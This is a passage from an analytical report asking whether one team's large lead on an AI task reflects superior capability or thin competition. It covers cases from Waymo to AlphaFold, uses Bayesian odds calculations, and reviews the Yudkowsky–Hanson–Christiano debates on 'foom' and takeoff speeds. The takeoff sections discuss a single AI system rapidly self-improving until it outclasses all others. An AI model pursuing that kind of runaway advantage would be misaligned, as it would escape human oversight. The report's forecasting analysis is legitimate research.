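An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, found a smaller but still large difference. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, including those without injuries, and found that Waymo had 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The results by city ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small (Carrier Management, 2026).

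These studies compare Waymo with people, so they don't show that its cars are safer than Tesla's or Zoox's. The institute couldn't make that comparison because only Waymo had released usable mileage data. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also cautioned Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles were driven by a system that no longer exists in the same form. Waymo's staff also help the cars remotely, about four times per hundred rides in California.

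Waymo has also had serious setbacks. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near San Francisco. In another incident, a car tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and banned it on 11 November. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had already stopped them from May to late July that year after similar incidents. The company says nobody was hurt in the recent incidents. But its comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so its good record is weak evidence about the kind of driving that regulators objected to.

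The freeway pauses have also affected the business. Hubbard found that rides in California fell 3% between the second and third quarters of 2026, although September was a record month. Waymo drove 18% more miles, but the share driven without a passenger rose from 41% to 48%. The service is still growing, though much less steadily than one might expect from its lead over Tesla.

### Advantages that build up with use

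Operating a taxi service produces driving data, one of several things that help keep a company ahead. If a dangerous situation occurs once in 10 million miles, Waymo's cars have probably encountered it about 27 times, whereas Tesla's would need 18 weeks at their best pace to encounter it once. But more experience doesn't guarantee a solution. Waymo made changes after the construction-zone incidents in May, and its cars still drove into closed areas in November.

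Another is evidence of safety, which takes a long time to collect because serious crashes are rare. Suppose a company's cars drive *M* million miles without a serious-injury crash. If their true rate is λ crashes per million miles, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−λM). This drops to 5% when

$$\lambda \approx \frac{3}{M}$$

so the company can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*M*. By Waymo's calculation, human drivers in its areas have 0.21 such crashes per million miles. The table shows how far a company would have to drive, without a single serious crash, to support different claims.

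| Claim | Miles needed | Time at Tesla's best weekly mileage | Time at Waymo's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer than human drivers | 14 million | 6 months | 4 weeks |
| At most half the human rate | 29 million | 1 year | 7 weeks |
| At most a fifth of the human rate | 71 million | 2½ years | 18 weeks |

One serious crash would make all these times longer. A company can buy more cars to collect the miles faster, but it has to put them on public roads before it has the evidence. The evidence also loses value when the software changes, as Reimer's warning implies, so even the leader has to keep collecting it.

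Permits are a third advantage. In August 2026 a second Californian regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, approved an expansion that raised the number of counties in Waymo's filings from 5 to 18. In October Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026). A long record probably makes permits easier to get, but it also gives regulators more incidents to examine. California won't let Waymo back on its freeways until the company shows its cars can recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles.

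Rivals copied AlphaFold's methods from a paper, but they can't copy these advantages that way. The advantages may come partly from an early start, though. Waymo's cars have been driving without anyone at the wheel since 2020, and when each year's work builds on the last, starting first can be enough to keep a team ahead. Waymo's lead is therefore stronger evidence that well-funded rivals can take years to catch up than that Waymo has better engineers.

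Tesla is instead trying to improve the driver assistance in its ordinary cars gradually until they no longer need a driver. Waymo calls this approach a "false summit", according to Lambert's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (2026), though Waymo has an obvious interest in saying so. Tesla's driverless mileage in Austin rose by 30% in one week in October. If Tesla can expand like that in other cities, it could catch up with Waymo in size without copying Waymo's system. It would still need to show that its cars are as safe as Waymo's.

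## Telling the explanations apart

Waymo may be ahead because it has better engineers or because it started earlier, and we can't determine which from more data about its lead. Most single-team leads have this problem, since every explanation implies that the leader will be ahead. The explanations differ in what they imply about what happens afterwards and about how the same team does on other tasks. So we can check whether the lead shrinks once strong rivals enter, whether a small team can match the result cheaply, and whether the leading team is also ahead on tasks where it has many rivals.

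### When strong rivals enter

A lead that came from an empty field should end soon after strong rivals arrive, while a lead that came from a capability advantage should continue. Tencent matched the first AlphaGo within about 13 months, which suggests that DeepMind's lead in Go came from an empty field. In protein structure prediction, DeepMind's margin grew in the competition round that Microsoft and Tencent entered, which looks more like a capability advantage.

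But rivals choose when to enter. Tencent started its Go program just after DeepMind published AlphaGo's design, so we can't separate the effect of a new rival from the effect of the paper. Companies also tend to enter when catching up starts to look affordable. If faster chips attracted newcomers and helped an existing rival close the gap in the same year, the newcomers could appear to have ended the lead. If a lead survives, the newcomers may not have tried very hard.

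The test works best when a strong rival is already working on the task and catches up before the leader explains its method. RoseTTAFold is the closest example. David Baker's group used it to approach AlphaFold 2's accuracy about seven months later, without a full description of AlphaFold 2's method. That suggests DeepMind's lead in 2020 was real but amounted to months rather than many years. Baker's group did have the advantage of knowing that the problem could be solved, which DeepMind hadn't known when it began.

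### When a small team matches the result

If a handful of people can match a result for a few thousand dollars, the task no longer requires anything that only a large company can buy. This is easier to check than the effect of new rivals, because papers usually list their authors and often report how much computing the work took.

This evidence weakens with time because replication gets cheaper whatever caused the lead. If the cost halves every six months as chips improve and better methods spread, a result that cost $6.4 million will cost $100,000 three years later. If a university group matches it then, we learn little about why the first team was ahead. Something similar happened in Stratego between 2022 and 2025. Cheap replication is much stronger evidence if it comes within months, and stronger still if the leader's methods are secret.

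A high replication cost is also ambiguous evidence. If matching a result takes $50 million, the leader may have had more money than its rivals but no better ideas. The replication cost also excludes what the leader spent searching for the method, which for AlphaFold 2 was probably much larger.

### One laboratory in several fields

Comparing one laboratory's results across several fields keeps the team roughly the same while the competition varies. DeepMind suits this comparison because it has worked on very different problems and its people move between them. Alexander Pritzel co-wrote both the AlphaFold 2 paper and the paper on DeepMind's first global weather model. Aja Huang, who placed AlphaGo's stones on the board against Lee Sedol, contributed to DeepMind's olympiad mathematics team in 2025.

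If DeepMind is much better than other laboratories in general, it should be far ahead even in crowded fields. If its leads depended on a lack of rivals, it should be behind, level or only briefly ahead in those fields. DeepMind had few strong rivals in Go and protein prediction, and it led both by a wide margin. It had more strong rivals in weather forecasting, olympiad mathematics and chatbots.

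### Weather forecasting

A conventional forecast starts from measurements of the atmosphere and solves the equations of physics on a supercomputer. A machine-learning model instead learns from decades of past weather how conditions change over, say, six hours. Feeding each prediction back into the model extends the forecast to ten days.

Several such models arrived close together. Researchers from the chipmaker Nvidia and several universities posted one in February 2022 (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, *FourCastNet*). Huawei followed in November with *Pangu-Weather* (2022), and DeepMind in December with GraphCast. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model beat the best conventional system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90% of 1,380 measures, and beat Pangu-Weather on 99.2% of 252. By 2024 Microsoft had a model called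 Aurora, and the European Centre had built its own AI model, AIFS. *MR-GNF* (2026) lists both among GraphCast's successors.

GraphCast's margin was small, even though it won 99.2% of comparisons, a rate similar to AlphaGo's against other programs. *Learning to Advect* (2026) compares several models' forecasts for 2020, using a score on which 1 is perfect. On one of its main measures, GraphCast and FuXi, a 2023 model from Fudan University in Shanghai, both scored 0.988 at three days, and Pangu-Weather scored 0.986. At ten days, FuXi led GraphCast by 0.645 to 0.573. GraphCast's lead in global forecasting therefore lasted about a year at most.

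Entering the field was cheap, which helps explain why so many teams did. Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast in about four weeks on 32 of Google's AI chips, or roughly 21,500 chip-hours. In a second paper on Nvidia's model, Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues (2022) reported training it in 67 minutes on 3,072 graphics processors, or about 3,450 processor-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, those runs would cost about $43,000 and $7,000, though neither figure includes failed experiments. GraphCast learned from an archive of past weather that rivals could also use.

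DeepMind still had no general lead in early 2026. In *AIFS ENS and ECM ENS Remain Top North America Medium-range Forecast Models*, the consultancy Climate Impact Company ranked the European Centre's AI system first for North American temperatures six to ten days ahead. DeepMind's GraphCast was competitive, but it was more than three years old, and DeepMind had newer models.

### Hurricane forecasts

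DeepMind has a clearer lead in hurricane forecasting. The US National Hurricane Center, which issues the official American forecasts, first used AI models in 2025. Its *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepMind's model predicted the paths of Atlantic storms slightly better than the center's forecasters up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, its path predictions beat those of the forecasters and every other model in the comparison from two to five days ahead. In forecasting storm strength, it was about level with the forecasters in the Atlantic, but some specialised hurricane models beat it in the eastern Pacific beyond two days.

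DeepMind's lead in predicting storm paths grew in 2026. Through 6 September, its model was as much as 30% more accurate than the official forecasts at five days, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Official five-day forecasts missed Atlantic storms by an average of 162 nautical miles in 2025, so a 30% improvement would be about 49 nautical miles. On storm strength, DeepMind's model was only about as accurate as the official forecasts, and a method that combines several models did best.

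These figures don't show how far DeepMind was ahead of other AI teams, because the 2026 comparison left out the European Centre's AI model. A comparison for Hurricane Isaias, which hit Florida in October, did include it. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind's models predicted the storm's path best, followed by the European AI system, an American government AI system, and the conventional models. This was only one storm. Several of the people who evaluate these models, including John Cangialosi, also co-wrote DeepMind's paper on its hurricane model, although DeepMind posts its forecasts publicly.

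A lack of rivals explains the results on storm strength better than the results on paths. The European AI model predicted paths well in 2025 but had essentially no skill at predicting strength. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) attributes this largely to the model's training data, a coarse record of past weather in which hurricanes tend to weaken too quickly. DeepMind also trained its model on records of nearly 5,000 actual storms. In August 2026 the European Centre introduced a simple correction that cut its model's errors in strength by a factor of three when developers tested it on the 2025 season. If the correction works as well on new storms, a rival will have closed much of the gap with little effort.

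More teams compete at predicting paths. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) finds that FuXi, Aurora and two DeepMind models generally predict them better than conventional or official forecasts do. DeepMind has still led for two seasons, which is probably the best evidence in its record for a capability advantage. It released the model's code and trained network in August 2026, as Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) announced. The 2027 season should therefore show how long the lead lasts once anyone can start from the same model.

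### Olympiad mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, enough for silver. Experts first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems ran for two or three days. No other team seems to have been at that level then. A year later DeepMind's Gemini scored 35, enough for gold, working from the problems in ordinary language within the students' time limit (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

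OpenAI got the same score as DeepMind, 35 points, and announced it on 19 July 2025, two days before Google did, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Only Google had officially entered, so olympiad graders certified its result but not OpenAI's. Both systems solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted. The tie is weaker evidence of equal ability than it looks, because teams of quite different strength could all have scored 35 if the sixth problem was much harder than the others.

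In July 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported a perfect 42 for a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* reported that Huawei had announced a perfect score too. An investor at Menlo Ventures then gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and China's Moonshot AI, and all four scored 42 (InternetUA, 2026). The contest can no longer show which team is ahead, because 42 is the maximum score.

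Doing well has also become very cheap. The software company Cline ran a model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek on the 2026 problems for 12 cents, and the model scored 30, one point above the gold-medal cutoff (*DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*). That excludes the cost of training the model, which was far higher.

Results in university-level programming are similar. Breuer (2025), in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, says that Gemini solved a problem that no university team solved. But OpenAI's system did better, solving all 12 problems, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025).

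### Chatbots

DeepMind started behind in chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. That April, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind. The merged lab announced Gemini in December, and its largest version performed about as well as GPT-4. The public could use that version from February 2024, so Google DeepMind was 9 to 11 months behind OpenAI, depending on whether one counts to the announcement or the release.

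DeepMind has since caught up with the leading group. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro was at the top of *MathArena*, which tests models on recent mathematics competitions, along with GPT-5 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI. As of December 2026, Gemini 4 is among the strongest public models, along with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. But DeepMind has never had as large a lead in chatbots as it had in Go.

DeepMind took the lead or came close to it in all five fields, which a mediocre team would be unlikely to do. It was far ahead for a long time only where it had few strong rivals, though hurricane path forecasting is a partial exception.

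### What differed besides the competition

DeepMind did not try equally hard in every field. It had described a chatbot called Sparrow two months before ChatGPT came out, but had not released it to the public. Some of its delay in chatbots may therefore reflect caution or a lack of interest in products rather than a lack of ability. Its leads in Go and proteins may likewise partly reflect effort, since it worked for years on one clear goal in each.

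The companies also differed in how much they published. DeepMind's rivals in Go and protein prediction could read its papers, which shortened its leads. OpenAI revealed little about how it had built GPT-4, which probably lengthened its lead. ChatGPT relied on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers had published in 2017. If Google had kept that design secret, Google might have been ahead of OpenAI.

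Staff also moved between laboratories. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlphaGo paper, had helped found OpenAI before the paper appeared. DeepMind later merged with Google Brain, so the laboratory that built Gemini was not quite the one that built AlphaFold. A capability advantage that depends on particular people can leave with them, and comparing fields ten years apart may miss this.

### An update in odds form

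We can work out roughly how much the chatbot record should change our minds. Let *T* be the hypothesis that DeepMind's famous leads came from thin competition, *C* the hypothesis that they came from a general capability advantage, and *E* the fact that it trailed in chatbots. Then

$$\frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(C \mid E)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid C)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that DeepMind had a 0.6 chance of trailing if the explanation is thin competition and a 0.2 chance if it is a general capability advantage. Seeing it trail then triples the odds of thin competition relative to a capability advantage. Someone who began with even odds should now favour thin competition by 3 to 1, or 75% if these are the only two explanations. Someone who began at 4 to 1 in favour of a capability advantage should still favour it, but only by 4 to 3.

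DeepMind's trailing in chatbots is weaker evidence for thin competition if DeepMind may not have been seriously trying to build a leading one. Suppose there is an even chance that it wasn't, and that in this case it would have trailed with probability 0.9 under either hypothesis. The chance of trailing is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75 under thin competition and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 under a capability advantage, so the odds shift toward thin competition by a factor of about 1.4 rather than 3.

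Multiplying in the olympiad tie as separate evidence would be a mistake, because Google's 2025 entry was a version of Gemini, and a laboratory that had caught up in chatbots was likely to do well in mathematics too. The hurricane record is more independent, but it supports a general capability advantage. If leading for two seasons is twice as likely under that explanation, the factor falls from 1.4 to 0.7, slightly in its favour.

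These numbers are too uncertain to show which of the two simple hypotheses is right. DeepMind's record fits a combination better, in which DeepMind is one of several very strong laboratories and gets far ahead mainly where the others aren't trying.

### The cases compared

The table applies the same questions to all the main cases. A question mark means the evidence for that cell is thin or indirect. The classification is this report's own.

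| Case | Active rivals | Appropriable value | Lead time | Replication cost | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go (first AlphaGo) | Few | Very low | About 13 months | 13 people at Tencent, using the published design | Few rivals |
| Protein structure (AlphaFold 2) | Few strong ones among about 100 teams | Low (?) | 7 months to a near match, 19 to a close one | Four million hours of computing for OpenFold's data | Few strong rivals, plus a capability advantage |
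| Proteins with drug molecules (AlphaFold 3) | Several | High (?) | About 4 months | Within reach of a university laboratory | Head start from AlphaFold 2 (?) |
| Stratego (DeepNash) | Very few | Close to zero | About 3 years | Millions of dollars in 2022 (?), a few thousand in 2025 | Few rivals, because nobody could sell the result |
| Dota 2 (OpenAI Five) | Few (?) | Low, except for game publishers | Unknown | About a fifth of the original computing when OpenAI retrained it | Nobody had a reason to repeat it (?) |
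| Driverless taxis (Waymo) | Several | High | A little over 2 years, by size of service (?) | Unknown, but includes years of driving | Early start, perhaps with a capability advantage (?) |
| Global weather (GraphCast) | Many | Low (?) | A year at most | About $43,000 for the final training run (?) | Many rivals kept the lead small and short |
| Hurricanes (DeepMind) | Several for paths, few for strength (?) | Low (?) | More than a year, and continuing | Unknown before the free release in August 2026 | Capability advantage on paths, few rivals on strength (?) |
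| Olympiad gold (OpenAI and DeepMind) | Many | Low for the medal, high for the models | 2 days between announcements | 12 cents to run a model in 2026, training cost unknown | No single-team lead |
| Chatbots (OpenAI, from GPT-4) | Several | High | 9 to 11 months (?) | Unknown, but very high | Early start and secrecy (?) |

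## Whether a lead on one task is evidence about general-purpose AI

People who cite AlphaGo or AlphaFold in discussions of general-purpose AI usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. One team pulled far ahead of every other team on some task.
2. The cause of that lead would also operate in general-purpose AI.
3. So one team could pull far ahead in general-purpose AI.

The first premise is true of Go and protein structure prediction. It is doubtful for Dota 2 and StarCraft II, because nobody knows how far behind other laboratories were.

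Whether the second premise is true depends on why the team was ahead. It is false if the team led because it had few rivals or because nobody could sell the result, since general-purpose AI has several rich developers and large revenues. If the team led because it was more capable, the premise can be true, but only if the team would have the same advantage over the developers of general-purpose AI. DeepMind beat university groups at protein prediction partly because it had more engineers and computing power, but OpenAI and Anthropic also have plenty of both.

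Choosing cases because one team got far ahead doesn't make either premise false, but it does make the conclusion less useful. A single example is enough to show that one team *could* get far ahead, but we can't tell from a few famous cases how likely that is.

### Yudkowsky's case from AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson began debating this in 2008, long before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky expected what he called "foom", one AI system improving within weeks or hours until it is far more capable than anything else. Hanson also expected AI to cause very rapid change, but thought the whole economy would share in it.

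As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson thought AI would need extensive knowledge of each field, along with specialised components that many companies would build and sell. A laboratory could not then get far ahead, because its rivals could buy the same components.

In a 2017 post for MIRI, the AI safety institute he helped found, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero contradicted this. It had one neural network where AlphaGo had two, and it used no expert games or hand-written features. DeepMind discarded the opening sequences and tactics that Go players had developed over centuries, and the program got stronger. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without AI improving itself.

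He also thought nobody else could simply build the same program because either Google had chips that others couldn't get, or DeepMind had unusual expertise in using published ideas, or both. He expected critics to object that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn everything by playing itself. He answered that people had the same rules to learn from and still needed centuries.

His explanation of DeepMind's lead did not hold up for long. Facebook matched AlphaGo Zero within seven months using ordinary graphics processors, so once other companies had the paper, they needed neither Google's chips nor DeepMind's expertise. The program's simplicity probably helped them, because a team that needs only one network and no expert games has less to copy. Simple methods therefore remove Hanson's reason for expecting small leads, but they also make it easier for rivals to catch up.

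### Hanson on how concentrated progress is

Hanson replied that computer science has long produced simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs. Programs sort lists faster than any person can, and linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, finds patterns that people would miss. He considered AlphaGo Zero a good new tool of this kind. But programmers solve most problems by combining many tools, and much of their work is managing the resulting complexity. Hanson added that the best evidence about whether broadly capable AI needs such complexity would come from broadly capable systems, once they existed.

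In 2018 Hanson framed the disagreement as one about how "lumpy" progress is. A team may jump far ahead if most progress comes from a few big advances and it finds one, but if progress comes from many small advances, no team is likely to find enough of them alone. He thought research on innovation clearly supported the second view for most fields, and he saw no reason to treat AI differently. AlphaGo Zero barely changed his mind, just as one big earthquake shouldn't much change an estimate of how often big earthquakes happen. He said two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

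Some invented numbers show why. Suppose an observer follows 20 tasks. If progress is ordinary, each task has a 5% chance of a huge advance over some period, and if progress is lumpy, each has a 20% chance. The chance of at least one huge advance is then

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\% \quad \text{or} \quad 1 - 0.8^{20} \approx 99\%$$

Someone who learns only that at least one such lead occurred should raise the odds of lumpy progress by a factor of about 1.5. The chance of at least two is 26% if progress is ordinary and 93% if it is lumpy, so learning of two should raise the odds by a factor of about 3.5. AlphaFold was arguably the second, in 2020, though in a very different field.

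Hanson also suggested a test that doesn't depend on famous cases. According to a paper in *Science*, citations are distributed in nearly the same way in most disciplines, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. A paper with 60 citations in a field that averages 20 therefore ranks about as high in its field as one with 15 in a field that averages 5. If machine learning depended unusually heavily on big advances, its top papers should be further above their field's average than top papers elsewhere. Hanson predicted that they wouldn't be, but gave no figures for machine learning.

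He acknowledged that the test would mislead if citations reflect only how a paper ranks within its field, because the curve would then look the same however unequal the advances are. He thought this unlikely, and proposed also looking at the value of patents.

A commenter on Hanson's post pointed to the first atomic bomb. It needed many small improvements, none of which produced any explosion alone, but together they took the yield from nothing to 22 kilotons. Results can therefore jump even when discoveries are small and evenly spread. One team could still get far ahead if it combined the last few discoveries in secret.

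### Whether important work attracts rivals

Paul Christiano attributed the jump in Go to the small investment in it. In a November 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, he reduced his wider position to two generalizations: giant jumps are surprising where many people are working and making steady progress, and many people will usually be working wherever there is a lot of money to be made. This position does not depend on how many parts an AI system needs.

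Two months earlier, in a discussion comparing AI with older technologies, Christiano distinguished innovations from industries. He was talking with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. An innovation can appear suddenly because few people are working on it, but it usually has little effect at first. The Wright brothers' aeroplane needed a great deal of improvement before it mattered much, and by then aviation was becoming an industry. Christiano accepted that the atomic bomb was close to an exception, but even there, the country that built it accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

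Yudkowsky thought general AI would have little effect until it was nearly complete. He said that having 95% of the technology for an artificial bacterium doesn't give you even 10% of the impact of one that can reproduce.

Christiano also doubted that a small team could win on ideas alone, because computing power can partly make up for worse software. He guessed that a year of software progress might be worth about as much as doubling the hardware. At that rate, a rival with eight times the hardware could match a team that was three years ahead in software.

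### EfficientZero

The November exchange began with EfficientZero, a new program that learned to play old Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. DeepMind's MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns for itself how a game behaves, had reached higher scores, but its standard version used 20 billion frames and a more efficient version, which replays past frames, used 200 million. Yudkowsky thought that DeepMind had put substantial effort into learning from fewer frames and that outsiders had beaten it by a wide margin. He wrote that, if so, the result falsified Christiano's view as applied to the AI of the time.

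EfficientZero learned more from each frame than MuZero did. After a move, MuZero learns from a few numbers, such as the reward it received. EfficientZero also predicts a summary of the next screen, made up of at least a few hundred numbers, and learns by comparing it with a summary of the screen that actually appears. An academic program called SPR already made similar predictions, but it didn't search ahead through possible moves as MuZero and EfficientZero do.

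EfficientZero used 2,000 times fewer frames than the more efficient version of MuZero, but that exaggerates the improvement because MuZero ended up playing better. A fairer measure is how many frames that version would need to reach EfficientZero's scores. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that it would need about four times as many as EfficientZero. EfficientZero's first author told Yudkowsky that the team had not measured this systematically.

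Christiano found a fourfold improvement unremarkable because, by his estimate, the two previous years had brought improvements of about four times and two times. MuZero had also never held the record for learning from so few frames, which had belonged to SPR, a method from a small academic group.

Yudkowsky answered that few people might also be working on the step that leads to general AI. If DeepMind and everyone else could leave this problem alone for two years, they could do the same with a more important one. Christiano agreed that his view depended on more important problems not being neglected in this way. He expected at least a thousand times as much effort to go into anything close to world-changing AI as went into EfficientZero's task. He said he would be really surprised if the paper turned out to be crucial for a field such as robotics, where much larger teams were at work.

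So both men could fit EfficientZero into their views, because Christiano expected jumps in neglected areas and Yudkowsky expected people to neglect areas that later proved important. Yudkowsky used human evolution as an analogy. An investor who wanted fast animals would have backed cheetahs over early humans until humans were nearly able to build cars. Yudkowsky thought general AI might likewise attract little investment until it was almost finished. Christiano thought AI would attract investment years before then, because it would become very valuable for speeding up research.

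The evidence soon supported Christiano. DeepMind published similar results almost immediately, so outsiders had not really pulled ahead of it. Someone at DeepMind also said that the lab had tried the main technique earlier, when it wasn't aiming to learn from little data, and that the technique hadn't helped. Yudkowsky accepted that a fourfold improvement over two years was normal and told Christiano "you win a Bayes point", meaning that the episode was some evidence for Christiano's view.

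Asked whether a group with a budget of a few million dollars a year might overtake several laboratories that each spent over a billion, Yudkowsky said it was possible but also conceded that he no longer mainly expected it. He thought a more likely start was a large laboratory publishing a seemingly modest improvement that then made something previously impossible work.

### What general-purpose models showed

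Hanson had said that broad systems would provide the best evidence. General-purpose models are such systems, and their design supports Yudkowsky. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, is mostly one very large transformer, and it could handle many tasks without a separate component for each. AI systems later passed the bar exam in 2023 and reached gold at the mathematics olympiad in 2025, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, traces both results to a common underlying technology. OpenAI's Alexander Wei said its olympiad model reached gold "not via narrow, task-specific methodology", as quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*.

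The industry looks more like what Hanson expected. Developers train their models on a large share of everything people have written and spend enormous amounts on computing. Several companies now sell these models, and the lead has passed from one company to another. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a 2026 commentary, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as too close to call, after a period when most insiders thought Anthropic had moved ahead.

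Yudkowsky and Hanson both thought the size of a lead would depend on how complex AI was. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights might be enough to build it, so one project could do everything itself. Hanson thought no project could do that, because AI would need countless parts from many suppliers. General-purpose models use a fairly simple method but need vast amounts of computing and data. Rivals can copy the method without learning many secrets, but the computing and data are so expensive that only those with billions of dollars can seriously compete. There are therefore several leading developers, rather than one project or an economy of specialists.

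Simple, general methods proved just as powerful outside Go, but they did not give one team a similar lead. AlphaGo Zero was therefore better evidence of how powerful these methods are than of how large a lead they would give one team elsewhere.

The history of language models also gives some support to Yudkowsky's point about neglected work. In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Christiano himself said that language modelling wasn't very competitive and was still at least a thousand times smaller than the semiconductor industry. OpenAI gained a lead from it, but Google DeepMind caught up with GPT-4 in less than a year. People may overlook an important approach, but they probably won't after it has succeeded publicly. Even so, if the next such approach has most of its effect within weeks, competitors who need months to catch up will be too late.

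New approaches will probably keep coming. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the landmarks on the way to today's language models. The first neural networks came in the 1950s, and later landmarks followed in 1967, 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024, so the gaps have been getting shorter.

The next approach might also need far less computing. A comment on *Foom and Doom 1*, a 2025 essay about a "brain in a box in a basement", estimates that matching the computation a human brain does in a lifetime costs roughly $200,000, and might cost $30,000 in five years. If a new method learned as efficiently as people do, a small team could afford to train a system. But a company with $1 billion to spend could afford 5,000 such runs at today's price, so the small team would have to keep its method secret to stay ahead. The comment also notes that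 a new approach could build on language models, which would give companies that already have the best ones a head start.

### Later scorings of the debate

The most detailed scoring comes from *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. To avoid picking convenient quotations, 1a3orn used a single 700-page collection of the debate from 2008 to 2013 and asked which man's followers would have been less surprised by later events.

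| Question | Who did better | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky | Language models do far more and have no need of it |
| Would AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky | Brain copies look as distant as they did in 2008 |
| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Hanson | Developers often reuse trained networks for new tasks |
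| Would one project's improvements help others? | Hanson | Most projects use transformers, so a better transformer helps them all |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson | Most progress since 2012 has needed far more computing |
| Can AI do without human knowledge? | Unclear | AlphaGo Zero could, but GPT-4 learned from human writing, and it is uncertain which matters more for future AI |
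| Will a few big insights be enough? | Hanson, on one reading | GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through many small changes |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done slightly better overall. The question about computing counts heavily against Yudkowsky, who had guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as smart as a human's. According to 1a3orn, the computing developers used for training doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, a roughly 65,000-fold increase. Yudkowsky later said he had predicted that simple designs would work well across many fields, as GPT-3 does, but 1a3orn searched the debate and couldn't find him clearly saying so.

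Some readers disagreed with particular verdicts. One objected that two language models can't exchange what they know, except by training one on the other's output, and that developers mostly retrain from scratch. This matters less for leads between companies, because a company can adopt a published design without getting anything from a rival's trained model. Another reader thought Yudkowsky was more accurate about general designs and how soon advanced AI would arrive, and Hanson about computing, investment and large commercial projects. That seems about right to me given the evidence, but only the topics where Hanson did better are directly relevant to how many developers can stay near the front.

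In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Alexander scored the later debate as "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally", based mostly on opinion. Christiano had predicted that world output would double over four years before it doubled in one. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave this a 69% chance, a figure that had fallen by about 4% after the debate. In an informal survey, the median answer moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strong agreement with Christiano) to 9 (strong agreement with Yudkowsky).

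Alexander found Christiano's case for gradual progress more natural. He compared AI to a long, gently sloping plateau, and wrote that even if travellers had met three cliffs in the past thousand miles, they would need quite a bit of evidence to expect a bigger one just ahead.

The two men also bet on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at at least 16%. AI won gold in 2025. Since Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely, the result would at least double the odds in favour of his view if the two numbers reflected their wider beliefs. But Christiano had warned that neither of them had thought about the question carefully.

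The medal was also weaker evidence of progress than it seemed. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems the winning systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve. Yudkowsky won a bet about how fast AI would improve, but Google and OpenAI tied, so no team had a lead in the contest that decided it.

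## How close the frontier developers are, and what could separate them

General-purpose AI has many rival developers and plenty of income, so if narrow leads came from a lack of either, we would expect a tie like the one at the olympiad. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year at the time of writing in 2026.

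A long lead in this market would therefore suggest that the leader has a capability advantage that rivals with billions of dollars couldn't buy. Short leads would be weaker evidence against such an advantage, because they would show only that no developer's advantage is large enough to outlast the others' efforts.

### Converting points into months

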